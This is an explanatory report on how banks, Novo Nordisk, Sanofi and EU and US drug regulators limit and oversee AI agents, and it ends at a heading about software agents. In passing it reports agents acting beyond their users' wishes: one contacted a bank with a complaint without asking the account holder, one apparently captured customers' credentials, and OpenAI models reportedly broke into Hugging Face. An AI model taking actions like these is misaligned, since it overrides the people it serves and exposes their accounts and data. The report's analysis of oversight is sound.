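The banks' findings are easy to overstate, partly because "unauthorised" can mean either that an agent lacks the bank's permission while doing what the customer asked, or that it does something the customer never wanted. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills said that the agents were largely following their users' instructions without the bank's permission. Axios also found apparent cases of agents doing things customers did not want, such as one that called a bank with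 a complaint without consulting the account holder. Neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed that any customer had lost money, and Morgan Stanley said it had observed no rogue agents on its platforms.

The only available count comes from Schwab, whose chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that the firm blocks attempts by the major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. He thinks people aren't yet using agents this way in their financial lives. However, the figure excludes any attempts that Schwab didn't recognise, such as those by agents that passed for the customer.

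### Protecting customers or protecting deposits

Customers have good reasons to want such an agent. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) suggests that agents could help households manage their daily finances and build long-term security. An agent could, for example, move idle savings whenever a better rate appeared. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, or $10 a year on $10,000, while the alternatives an agent might choose pay at least 3.3%, or $330.

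David Sacks, the White House AI czar, objected to describing customer-authorised agents as if they were attackers. He said that sharing a password with an agent may violate a bank's terms but is "in no way" a cyberattack, and that banks should support such agents. But he called full access with a customer's credentials a different category of risk, and suggested read-only access for banks that want limits.

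Theo Wasserberg of the fintech company Embat proposes letting agents do more by giving them digital mandates instead of open-ended credentials (*Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts*, ABC Money, 2026). Businesses have long used mandates to let other people act on their accounts, with defined limits, dual approvals and a record of who authorised what. Unlike a password, a digital mandate could allow an agent to pay a customer's electricity bill up to $200 a month and do nothing else.

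The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings, according to a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. He also warned that losing cheap deposits would affect the loans that banks fund with them. Danny Lohrfink, cofounder of Wealth.com, said in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that friction keeps customers' money in cash, which banks can lend at higher rates. He nevertheless opposes letting agents transfer money unsupervised, because wire transfers can't be undone.

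JPMorgan's own conduct gives some support to both explanations. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that the bank has begun a pilot of Smart Cash, a tool that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to increase the yield. The bank therefore accepts software that moves customers' money for a better return, provided the software is its own. That is consistent with a concern for security, since the bank can test and limit its own tool, but it also keeps the customer's business with JPMorgan. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* reports that the bank's earlier dispute with Plaid over access to customer data ended in 2025 with an agreement under which JPMorgan gets paid.

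Deposits can't fully explain the banks' limits, because companies that hold none have also blocked agents. Amazon blocked Muse in September, saying it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, and Delta and Yelp have imposed their own blocks. JPMorgan also opposed password sharing long before Muse. Its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, treats competition for deposits as an old problem and says in NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained* that password sharing "is not secure."

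US law does not yet settle what customers may demand of their banks. In October 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that required banks to share account data, for free, with third parties the customer had authorised. Bank trade groups sued, a federal court blocked enforcement, and the first compliance date, in April 2026, passed without effect. The bureau is now reconsidering who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge. The original rule covered only access to data, so restoring it would not by itself give an agent the right to make transfers. Regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions.

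Before banks could loosen these limits, agents would need a way to prove who owns them and what their owners have allowed. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for logging in, is working with other organisations on verifiable digital credentials for individuals. An agent could point to such a credential to show that a particular person had authorised certain actions. The alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, thinks banks are right to limit or exclude agents until they can prove authorisation in this way. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let a personal agent signal that it is acting for a customer. The signal would help a bank recognise legitimate agents, but a malicious agent could omit it, or fake it if the bank cannot verify it.

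The brokerage Robinhood already offers a limited version. Its accounts for agents keep the agent's money separate from the customer's other savings, cap what the agent can do and include a kill switch, though the customer bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. JPMorgan says it is committed to secure connections for agents but has set no date for letting them act on accounts. If JPMorgan and other banks still refuse even small, capped transfers once they can verify agents, the suspicion about deposits will be harder to dismiss.

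In November, some AI companies moved towards the banks' position. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Google and Anthropic introduced read-only tools for analysing a customer's finances. Meanwhile, Citi, Citizens and PNC changed their terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do.

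## Novo Nordisk and Sanofi: agents for regulatory documents, research and office work

Drug companies use AI mainly to prepare documents, analyses and plans. The steps they reserve for people are usually approvals or scientific decisions, whereas the banks' limits mostly protect money and accounts. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, uses language models to draft reports on its clinical trials. Sanofi, a French drug maker, has an AI assistant that most of its employees use, and it is adding agents in sales, human resources, procurement and IT. Both companies have said much more about the time AI saves than about what their agents are allowed to do.

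### How Novo drafts a clinical study report

After a company tests a medicine in a trial, it writes a clinical study report, which can be up to 300 pages long. The report describes how the company conducted the trial, how it analysed the data and what it found. Regulators use it to judge whether the medicine works and is safe. It is a central part of the common technical document, the set of files a company submits to get a medicine approved.

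*From 12 weeks to 10 minutes*, a case study by Novo's database supplier MongoDB, describes how Novo used to write trial reports. Statisticians analysed the trial data and produced tables and figures. Technical writers copied these into report templates and wrote the text. Long checks followed to make sure the numbers agreed and nothing was missing. A staff writer finished about 2.3 reports a year.

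Novo began building the replacement, NovoScribe, in mid-2023. Trial reports contain many similar passages, so Novo splits the text into short, reusable pieces. Tobias Kröpelin, the project's technical lead, told MongoDB for another case study that a person chooses the best of five versions of a passage, and that version goes into the database. A language model may word the same point differently each time, and Kröpelin says a tightly regulated company needs clear, predictable results.

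For a new trial, the statisticians still produce their tables first. NovoScribe then looks for the stored passages that best match each result. It compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so a table of side effects can lead to a passage about side effects even if the wording differs. The language model uses these passages and the trial's results to draft the report section by section, following Novo's content rules. The draft shows the source of everything in it, so the authors can check it before others review and approve the report.

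A sentence built from approved wording can still be wrong. For example, a stored passage might have gaps for the number of participants who stopped treatment because of nausea and the number who took the drug. If the software takes the first number from the placebo column, the sentence will still read normally, and a reviewer will notice the error only by checking the table. A flaw in the stored passage itself would be worse, because it could appear in every report that uses the passage.

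Novo set the order of these steps in advance, so NovoScribe is closer to a workflow than to an agent. The fixed order is probably part of why it works. Louise Lind Skov, who leads the project, told The Information that Novo had tested ChatGPT and Meta's Llama models for years, and that correcting their errors sometimes took longer than writing everything by hand. MongoDB, however, reports that the experiments succeeded within weeks. Both accounts may be accurate if Skov was describing attempts that relied more on the model and less on approved text.

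### From weeks to minutes

The best-known claims about NovoScribe are that it cut the work on a report from weeks to minutes and the staff from 40 or more people to three. Novo's employees supplied the figures, but the companies that sell Novo its technology published them. The version in Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* doesn't match the one from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business.

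| Source | Before | After | What the "after" figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, *From 12 weeks to 10 minutes* | About 12 weeks | 10 minutes | Generating the draft, without the checks |
| MongoDB, other case study | Up to 19 weeks with review and approval; 42 staff | 90% less writing time; three full-time staff | Writing, apparently with some human review |
| Anthropic | More than 10 weeks | 10 minutes; review cycles halved | Drafting, with review given separately |
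| AWS | Up to 15 weeks; 40 to 50 people | "Minutes"; a team of three | Generating the draft, though AWS implies the whole job |

The software takes ten minutes to produce a draft. Waheed Jowiya, Novo's digitalisation strategy lead, told MongoDB that the rest of the time goes into quality checks. The 12 weeks were how long a team of statisticians, scientists and authors needed to compile a report, so the comparison is between people's working time and a computer's running time.

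The 90% figure is more informative. A 90% cut from 12 weeks leaves six working days, far more than ten minutes. Kröpelin explained that the saving could be much higher, but people still need to review each report. The staff numbers are roughly consistent with this. At 2.3 reports each, 42 writers would finish about 97 reports a year. If three people handle the same number, each has seven or eight working days per report, which is enough to check a draft but not to write one.

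AWS's version is harder to believe if it describes a single report. Forty-five people working for 15 weeks would put in 675 person-weeks, but a writer who finishes 2.3 reports a year spends about 23 weeks on each. Perhaps the 40 to 50 people included statisticians and doctors who spent only a few days on each report, or perhaps AWS mistook Novo's whole writing staff for the team behind one report.

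Novo has not published a before-and-after figure for the whole process, including review and approval. As a rough estimate, if drafting took 12 of the 19 weeks and review took the other seven, cutting drafting time by 90% and review time by half would reduce the total to just under five weeks. Review would take about three and a half of those weeks.

It is also unclear when the number of writers fell from 42 to three. When MongoDB reported the ten-minute figure, apparently in 2024, NovoScribe was compiling about 30% of Novo's reports, and the company expected to pass 90% by the end of that year. At 30%, the other reports would still have needed about 29 writers, so the figure of three must be from a later stage or a forecast. The Claude versions in MongoDB's and AWS's accounts are also several generations old, so the current system may be faster and more accurate.

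The published accounts contain much less about errors than about speed, although error rates matter more in a trial report. MongoDB reports "significantly reduced error rates" but gives no figures, and Anthropic says regulators have responded well but names none. Novo has a strong reason to hurry, since Jowiya estimates that getting a medicine to market one day sooner is worth around $15 million. Finishing a report faster brings in that money only if the report was holding up the application.

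### Who decides at Novo

Kröpelin told MongoDB that Novo "can't have a machine owning the document," which sounds like a permanent rule. Ibrahim Kamstrup-Akkaoui, Novo's vice president of data systems innovation, described a more temporary one. He told Pharmaceutical Technology that people need to stay in the loop "to some extent" until AI has shown, over enough cases, that it makes fewer errors than the manual process.

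The two positions may be compatible, since Novo could stop checking every sentence once the error rate is low enough and still require a named employee to approve the report. But Kamstrup-Akkaoui's test also requires an error rate for the manual process, and Novo has published neither rate. The comparison would also depend on which errors the company counts, because a simple count treats a misplaced comma the same as an omitted death.

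Kamstrup-Akkaoui's teams are testing agents on work that comes before and after the report. Some agents help set up the systems that collect trial data. Others compare different regulators' requirements and find where Novo has to change its standard submission for each. An agent that overlooks a requirement could delay an approval, although the regulator would probably notice the gap.

Novo has also built an agent with Microsoft that has more freedom than NovoScribe. Healthcare Digital's *Microsoft & Novo Nordisk* describes how a researcher asks a scientific question in ordinary language, such as whether a drug worked less well in patients with kidney disease. The agent finds the relevant data, writes code, runs the statistical analysis and explains the result. It draws on trial records covering more than 200,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year). Novo and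 Microsoft ran thousands of automated tests before deploying it. Rasmus Andersen, who works on the project at Novo, says the agent drafts the analysis and the scientist decides what to do with it.

Biostatisticians and other experts validate the agent's results before they influence major scientific decisions, but this check protects better against false benefits than against missed ones. If the agent wrongly finds that a drug helps some group of patients, Novo will study the finding further and probably discover the mistake. One of the tool's purposes is to help researchers drop weak ideas sooner, so if it misses a real effect, a researcher may drop the idea at once, and nobody will have a reason to look again.

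The number of results also makes checking harder. Novo used to pursue five to ten strong ideas a quarter and says it can now evaluate more than 50. Even if all 50 were wrong, a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag two or three as promising. The scarce specialists whose workload the agent was supposed to reduce must then spot these false alarms.

Novo restricts who may build software less than Goldman Sachs, which took coding tools away from its traders. Jowiya, who has a doctorate in molecular biology and little programming experience, makes prototypes with Claude Code, as do other non-programmers on his team. According to Anthropic, this has helped an 11-person team extend NovoScribe to patient guides and to protocols for testing medical devices. A prototype is easier to allow than a trader's program because a development team can rebuild it before anyone depends on it.

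### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

Novo Nordisk (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI on 14 April. It covers research, manufacturing, supply chain, distribution and office work. The company plans to start with pilot projects and reach "full integration" by the end of 2026. It promises "strict data protection, governance and human oversight", but does not specify which tasks an agent may do alone, which actions need approval or who would approve them.

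Buntz (2026), in *After 9,000 announced job cuts, Novo Nordisk taps OpenAI*, called the release thin on specifics and noted that Novo's chief executive, Mike Doustdar, named no workflows in his video about the deal. Doustdar did tell Reuters that the partnership would make scientists faster and slow hiring. In 2025, Novo had announced more than 9,000 job cuts, about 11% of its workforce, which it presented as a way to streamline the company.

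A narrower agreement with Anthropic followed on 16 September. According to Novo Nordisk's *Novo and Anthropic will collaborate to advance drug discovery with Claude* (2026), Novo will first test Claude Science, Anthropic's software for researchers, on particular research workflows, and will use Claude for "agentic software engineering". The companies disclosed no financial terms (Jensen, *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development*, 2026). The announcement mentions "robust data governance and human oversight", nearly the same wording as in April, but gives no details. It also doesn't specify what permissions agents that change software will have, such as whether they may put their own code into use.

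The two promises therefore show that Novo wants people involved, but they don't specify where. The company's data policy is more precise, so an outsider could tell what would break it. Novo told Reuters in November that it does not give AI laboratories its proprietary data to train their models, and Sanofi follows the same policy.

### Sanofi's Concierge and its sales agent

Sanofi has gone further than Novo in putting one AI assistant between its employees and its office systems. In Computer Weekly's *Emmanuel Frenehard, chief digital officer, Sanofi*, Frenehard says that 65,000 of the company's more than 80,000 employees use the assistant, Concierge, every month. They now deal with an agent instead of a "system of record", the database that holds the official version of, say, a contract or an order. The monthly figure doesn't show how many of them let Concierge do more than answer questions.

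To build it, Sanofi first had to bring its data together. Frenehard describes the company as the product of 53 years of acquisitions "that were never integrated successfully". Parts of the company kept separate stores of data, which he calls "data dumps", and used different names for the same kinds of things. Sanofi moved the data to a platform from the US company Snowflake and now runs agents there, some of them built with another supplier, Elementum. The shared platform lets Sanofi set and check permissions in one place. It also makes overly broad permissions riskier, because an agent could reach data that used to sit in another department's system.

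Sanofi's Concierge for Field agent prepares sales representatives for visits to doctors. According to Express Pharma's *Sanofi launches AI agent for field teams using Snowflake Cortex AI*, when a representative asks for a plan, the agent identifies the highest-priority doctor based on specialty and prescribing history. The representative can review earlier contacts with that doctor and have the agent email the plan. Decideo's *Sanofi choisit Snowflake pour accélérer le développement de médicaments avec l'IA* reports that the agent cuts several hours of research to seconds. Both articles rely on Snowflake's announcement, which includes no measure of the plans' quality.

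In this description, the agent's only action is to email the representative. It does not contact the doctor, and a person makes the visit. But choosing which doctor comes first is a large part of the decision, and a representative who has to plan five visits before lunch will probably follow the agent's order. If the data leaves out a doctor who has just moved to a new hospital, the representative may never learn that visiting that doctor was an option.

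### Human resources, procurement and IT

Sanofi uses agents in human resources, where they can affect people's careers. Ducellier's *Sanofi nettoie son SIRH pour y lâcher ses agents IA* reports that the company cleaned up its HR information system before letting agents use it. The agents cover tasks from recruitment to coaching, and Ducellier lists coordination with the IT department among the good practices that emerged from the projects.

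LeMagIT's *IA : les données restent l'angle mort de la transformation des RH* explains why such a clean-up matters in HR departments generally. Julien Muller of the HR software company PeopleSpheres says that an AI tool can give only very limited answers unless the data has a consistent structure. Mathilde Le Coz, president of the French association Lab RH, adds that a company needs to know how data moves between its recruitment, payroll and personnel software, and who is responsible for which data. She warns that AI will make a lot of mistakes without experts who understand this.

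Some of these mistakes would cause permission problems. For example, an agent might be allowed to show coaching notes only to an employee's manager. If the HR system still lists the employee's manager from before a reorganisation, the agent will follow the rule but show the notes to the wrong person. Such outdated records are likely in a company built from acquisitions.

Clean data can still lead to unfair results. Eric Gras of the job site Indeed warns that a tool fed with years of a company's past decisions will amplify the biases in them. Even if a manager makes the final choice, a recruitment agent could exclude candidates by ranking them too low for the manager to see. *How Sanofi is putting people at the heart of AI transformation*, by Adecco Group, a staffing company that also provides Sanofi with coaching, describes some responsibilities as "firmly human". For that phrase to mean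 much in recruitment, people would have to regularly review the candidates the agent had rejected, as well as conduct the final interview.

Snowflake says in its announcement that Sanofi is deploying agents in procurement, among other areas, but doesn't describe the agents' tasks or limits, so it is unclear whether they only compare suppliers' offers or can also accept one.

Sanofi has let AI agents attack its own websites to find security flaws. Clubic's *Les hackers IA de YesWeHack ont débusqué des failles chez Sanofi* describes the trial, which Sanofi presented in October 2026 with YesWeHack, a French security firm. Sanofi chose five web applications, some live and others test copies. A customer enters the site's address, sets how much effort the agents should spend and schedules the start. The agents then map the site, list attacks to try and carry them out without a person choosing each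 step.

On one site, the agents ran 443 tests on 65 entry points. A full run took less than three hours, while human experts need days. The flaws they found included a way around a security code when registering a bank card. On the two sites where human hackers had also been searching for flaws in return for rewards, the agents reported 12 flaws, three of them serious. People had already reported more than half of the flaws the agents found. The cost can also rise quickly.

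These agents do much the same work as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, but Sanofi had picked the targets and warned its security monitoring team. It also had to open its web firewall, which blocks suspicious requests. The agents got through one layer, but the next still stopped them, which hindered the trial but is reassuring about the firewall. The agents produce a list of flaws, so a mistaken entry wastes some of an engineer's time. An attack that damages a live shop would do more harm, so choosing whether to test live sites or copies matters as much as reviewing the results.

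Pradeep Bandaru, who directs Sanofi's AI platforms, says in LeMagIT's *Recherche : Sanofi implémente une IA sur site pour éviter le cloud* that because agents work on their own, the company has to limit what they can do and be able to verify that they stay within those limits. He wants to trace where data came from and what happened to it on the way into the AI servers, so that Sanofi can audit the whole process. This is stricter than a final human check, because an approver who sees only the finished plan can't tell which records it left out.

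Opella, the former Sanofi consumer-health business that makes the painkiller Doliprane, uses agents to speed up its marketing reviews, but a person gives final approval. Journal du Net's *D'une semaine à 20 minutes* reports that 14 agents, with another to coordinate them, check social media posts and other marketing. One compares a post's claims with those Opella is allowed to make. Others look for mandatory warnings or read the text in a video.

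Validating an item used to take a week and now takes 20 minutes. The doctors and pharmacists who did this work had complained of overload. But Opella also says that AI lets it produce up to 30 times as much content. If output rises that much and a person still approves each item, the approvers will have less time for each one unless they rely on the agents' assessments.

### Faster research and the models behind it

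By November 2026, drugmakers were keener to talk about using AI to discover medicines than about using it to write reports. Scientists at GSK, Bristol Myers Squibb, Novartis, Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk, AstraZeneca and Sanofi say AI has cut by up to half the time needed to produce new molecules and bring them to clinical trials, according to a Reuters story of 20 November published by CNA.

Much of this work does not involve agents. A molecule-design model takes a description of what a drug should do and proposes chemical structures, or predicts which of several structures is likely to be toxic. It has no account, places no orders and runs no experiments, so its accuracy matters far more than limits on its autonomy. Chemists choose a proposal, make and test the substance, and use the results to improve the next design. A bad proposal wastes some weeks in the laboratory, but the experiment usually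 reveals the mistake.

Novo says it now needs about three of these cycles of design, manufacture and testing instead of eight, and that each takes four weeks instead of eight. If the cycles follow one another, the total falls from 64 weeks to 12. Novartis says the whole period from the start of a project to a drug candidate has dropped from three years to between 18 months and two years. Both figures are the companies' own averages, and neither covers the human trials that come next.

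Sanofi's main example involves human trials. Sanofi says an AI-enabled approach saved at least a year on lunsekimig, an asthma treatment, by letting the company skip a dose-selection study. As with a trial report, AI did the preparatory work and people made the decision, but the stakes were higher because a poorly chosen dose could expose patients to side effects or make a useful drug look weak.

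The overall effect on medicines is still small. In March, researchers counted 129 AI-enabled drug candidates in clinical testing, up from about 117 eight months earlier, and most were at an early stage. Waqas Haque, an oncology fellow at the University of Chicago who worked on the count, expects a sharp rise within three years but doubts that these drugs will reach approval any sooner, because human trials and regulators remain bottlenecks. Frenehard wants Sanofi to halve the 10 to 12 years it takes to develop a drug, but he says this goal is "not mathematically tracked".

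Sanofi's newest research agents are for preparatory work. In *Q&A*, Buntz (2026) interviewed Jonas Béal of Owkin, a French-American company building three specialist agents for Sanofi under a five-year licence. The agents will begin with competitive intelligence and decision support. The deal does not include Owkin's system for designing experiments to test the AI's own hypotheses, though Béal considers validation the real bottleneck.

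That boundary could move if Bristol Myers connects its design models to automated laboratories, as it wants to do next. A proposed molecule could then lead to an experiment with less human work in between. The company would have to decide which substances the system may make, how much it may spend and when it needs a chemist's approval. At Sanofi, Béal expects the validation and trust gained from the first agents to be the basis for more automated ones.

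## Europe's draft rule on AI in medicine manufacturing

Novo Nordisk and Sanofi largely decide for themselves how far to trust AI with reports, sales plans and research, but they may have less choice in their factories. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, an addition to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules under which companies make and check medicines. The draft would keep language models, and therefore the agents built on them, out of the manufacturing tasks that matter most for patients. It is not yet in force, and regulators are considering whether to soften it.

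Inspectors working through the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with PIC/S, a scheme that medicines inspectorates in many countries use to align their rules. The guide's existing annex on computerised systems, Annex 11, was last substantially updated in 2011. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, it contains no systematic requirements for training data or for explaining a model's outputs. Annex 22 would add such requirements.

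### Which models the draft allows

PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers machine-learning models, which learn from training data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In critical uses, it allows only static, deterministic models.

A static model stops learning before the company starts using it. A dynamic model keeps adapting to new data during use, so test results from January may no longer apply in June. The company can retrain a static model, but it then has to assess the new version and normally test it again.

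A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. If it rejects a photograph of a vial once, it will reject that photograph every time. A probabilistic model's output may vary even when the input is the same. Language models, for example, usually generate each word by a weighted random draw, so the same notes can produce two different summaries.

A use is critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity (the completeness and accuracy of records). The draft doesn't list critical uses, so each company has to classify its own uses.

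Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that the word "agent" does not appear in the draft. An agent falls outside the permitted group because it contains a language model. It also chooses its own steps, so it may consult different records on two runs of the same task. A developer can remove much of the randomness by making the model always take the most probable word, but the agent would still be excluded because the draft excludes generative AI and large language models by name.

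The draft lets a company use a language model for non-critical purposes if trained staff take responsibility for checking that its outputs are suitable. It offers no such arrangement for critical uses, so human approval would not make a language model permissible there.

### Testing a model that inspects vials

Under the draft, a company can use a camera and a static, deterministic model to pick out defective vials of injectable medicine if it can show that the model works. The draft allows this even though the use is critical, since a cracked vial can let in bacteria. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper by the international drug industry federation IFPMA, explains why companies would want such a model. Some countries require inspection of every filled vial, which is slow by hand, and older inspection software rejects many good vials.

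Before testing starts, an expert in the process has to describe what the model is for, including the rare inputs it may meet, and set the pass marks. These must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The company therefore needs to know how many defects its human inspectors catch, and Drapeau says most organisations have never measured such error rates. It also has to divide the test into relevant subgroups, such as types of defect. These invented results show why:

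| Defect | Vials in the test | Caught by inspectors | Caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 900 | 828 (92%) | 882 (98%) |
| Glass particle in the liquid | 100 | 80 (80%) | 60 (60%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 908 (90.8%) | 942 (94.2%) |

The model does better overall but misses twice as many glass particles, which could end up in a patient's vein. A single pass mark would hide this difference. Each subgroup also has to be large enough to support a conclusion. If the test included only 30 vials with particles and the model caught them all, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. The test also needs good vials, because without them a model that rejected every vial would get a perfect score.

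The test data must be independent, meaning that the company has not used it to develop the model. A new photograph of a cracked vial that already appears in the training data would not normally count as independent. The people who train the model should never have had access to the test data. If a company can't ensure this, anyone who may have seen the test data can work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

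The company also has to record which features of the input led to each decision in the test, for example with a heat map over the photograph. If the map highlights the edge of the tray instead of the crack, the model may have learned to identify the tray, because the cracked vials in its training data came on a different one. It would then pass the test but fail when the factory changed its trays. Someone has to review these features before the company approves the test results.

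Where applicable, the system must log the model's confidence in each answer. If confidence is very low, the company should consider having the model return "undecided", and an inspector could then check the vial. The draft doesn't specify a confidence threshold. A higher threshold would send more vials to inspectors, but it still wouldn't catch defective vials that the model passes with high confidence.

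Once the model is in use, the company must keep measuring its performance and checking that the inputs still resemble those in the test. The draft mentions watching for deteriorating light. If the company switches to a supplier whose glass is slightly greener, it must decide whether to retest the model and justify any decision not to.

A company may test a model less thoroughly if the model only advises a person who makes the decision. The company must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and it may need to have every output reviewed. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, writes in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online) that relying on human review is the harder option for most teams, because they have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

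### An assistant that drafts deviation reports

A deviation is a departure from an approved procedure or an expected condition, such as a refrigerator that should stay below 8°C reaching 11°C for two hours. Having a language-model assistant turn the operator's notes into a draft report is probably a non-critical use. European Pharmaceutical Review gives summarising deviation reports as an example of what the draft rule would still allow, provided that a trained employee reviews the output and remains responsible for it.

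But other people will use the report to decide what to do with the medicine in the refrigerator. If the assistant wrongly writes "20 minutes" and the employee doesn't notice, the company has a false record and may sell a spoiled batch. The use can therefore be called non-critical only if the employee compares the draft with the temperature log.

The case is weaker if the assistant also proposes how serious the deviation is. Bhandari advised a European drug company whose AI tool did this, with the quality team approving each classification. At one site, the tool rated every deviation as medium or low risk, though some should have been high. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the model gave lower scores when it didn't find familiar words from its training data, such as "sterile". Each classification looked plausible to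 the people who approved it, and the reviewers noticed the error only when they compared several months of results by site. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on. Annex 22 lists geographical sites among the possible subgroups for testing, and testing by site could have revealed the problem before launch.

### The Qualified Person and an agent that releases batches

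Annex 22 does not mention the Qualified Person, a specific legal role in EU medicines law, although summaries of the draft sometimes use the term for the trained employee who checks a language model's output. Directive 2001/83/EC, the main EU law on human medicines, requires every manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, with a prescribed education and practical experience. Before a batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person must certify in a register that the company made and checked it in accordance with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. Colleagues can do much of the checking, but only a Qualified Person can certify the batch. Member states can provide for the suspension of a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting these duties.

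A company might build an agent that reads the production record, the laboratory results and any open deviations, and then releases the batch in the warehouse system. The draft would prohibit this because the agent uses a language model in a critical task. The directive already prohibits it because a Qualified Person has to certify the batch. Even if EMA dropped the exclusion of language models, the agent could not lawfully replace that person, and neither could a static model that had passed every test. The company should therefore deny the agent permission to change a batch's status.

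A company is more likely to want an agent that summarises the records for the Qualified Person, who then certifies the batch. That could satisfy the directive but would probably still conflict with the draft. If the summary left out a failed sterility test, the Qualified Person might release a contaminated batch, so the agent's work could directly affect patients. The company could argue that the use isn't critical because the Qualified Person also reads the full record, but then the agent would save much less time.

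### Risk or technology

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). At a meeting in February, industry associations asked EMA to consider allowing language models in critical uses under a robust risk-based framework. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that many commenters argued the guide should not categorically prohibit a technology.

IFPMA objects that the draft is too prescriptive and would prefer to build on the industry's existing framework for managing quality risks, adjusting the scrutiny to how much a model influences a decision and what happens if the decision is wrong. A language model that searched batch records for extra problems after people had completed all their usual checks might then need only modest controls, because the company would be no worse off if the model missed something. For models that keep learning, IFPMA suggests that a company and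 its regulator could agree in advance on the performance each update must reach. It is also concerned that other countries may adopt the restrictions through PIC/S.

Drapeau adds that drug factories already depend on people, whose output also varies, so companies train them, test them on particular tasks and monitor their work. He proposes testing a particular person together with a particular version of an AI system, for instance to see whether a reviewer working under time pressure notices a fabricated reference.

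Drapeau also explains why several of the draft's controls are hard to apply to a language model. Two of these difficulties seem manageable. He says a company can't prove that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen, but the draft allows companies to collect test data after training has finished, so the model can't have been trained on it. A supplier may also change a model without the customer noticing, but a company can avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own computers.

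The other two are more serious. When a language model explains its answer, it generates more text, which may not reflect how it reached the answer. The probability it assigns to its words does not measure whether a statement is true, so a confidence threshold can't reliably catch an invented laboratory result.

The regulators' concerns are clearest in the questions for experts listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, its page on a workshop about the draft. EMA asked how reliably guardrails (safeguards around a model) can prevent invented data and wrong recommendations. It was particularly concerned about uses where errors are hard to detect but could seriously harm patients. It also asked whether guardrails still work after the model changes, what happens when a supplier controls them, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight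 would be enough.

These concerns give some support to a categorical rule. A risk-based system needs an estimate of how often a model makes errors, and a company can't estimate that if it can't detect them. The argument is strongest for open-ended tasks, such as finding the cause of a contamination. It is weaker where a simple program can check the answer, such as when a language model copies a batch number from a scanned form.

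### The workshop and the draft's status

EMA held the workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was open, and on the second day, the group drafting Annex 22 reviewed the experts' contributions in private. According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry and professional associations were to lead all six topics, which included human oversight, validation and the limits of a risk-based approach. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators. It expected the workshop to produce a report.

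Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, had already described the main decision in Bioprocess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026). The drafters must decide whether the text can shift its focus from whether a model is deterministic to how it affects patients and products and how a company can reduce the risk. Drapeau infers from the workshop that EMA is seriously reconsidering the exclusion, though EMA has not announced a change.

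As of early December 2026, Annex 22 is still a draft, so its restrictions on language models are only proposals. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of sending a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. By June, the expected publication date had moved to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI. Until then, manufacturers must still follow the existing GMP rules, including Annex 11.

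### The American approach

The United States has no manufacturing regulation specifically for AI. *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the general GMP regulations as flexible enough to cover AI. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions about medicines, including decisions about manufacturing. The draft gives a seven-step method for judging whether a model is credible enough for a defined use, with more evidence required where the risk is higher. In August 2026 Drapeau still described the guidance as a draft.

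The two agencies also work together. Potter reports in *Innovating Regulation* that two FDA employees serve on the group drafting Annex 22. In January 2026 the agencies jointly published ten broad principles for AI in drug development, which include a risk-based approach but do not deal specifically with manufacturing.

In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications, procedures and master production records without properly reviewing them. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports that the letter requires an authorised member of the company's quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. Under US rules, the quality unit is the department that approves or rejects batches.

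An agent could therefore not release a batch on its own under either the FDA's position or the European draft. The FDA's position could allow an agent to summarise records for the person who decides, provided the quality unit reviews its work, whereas the European draft would probably exclude such an agent even with a careful reviewer. The FDA has not said clearly how thorough the review must be, or whether a company may check a tool less closely once it has proved reliable. National Law Review expects quality staff to be reluctant to reduce their checks while they could be held responsible for a violation.

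## Amazon, GitHub and Anthropic: agents that write software

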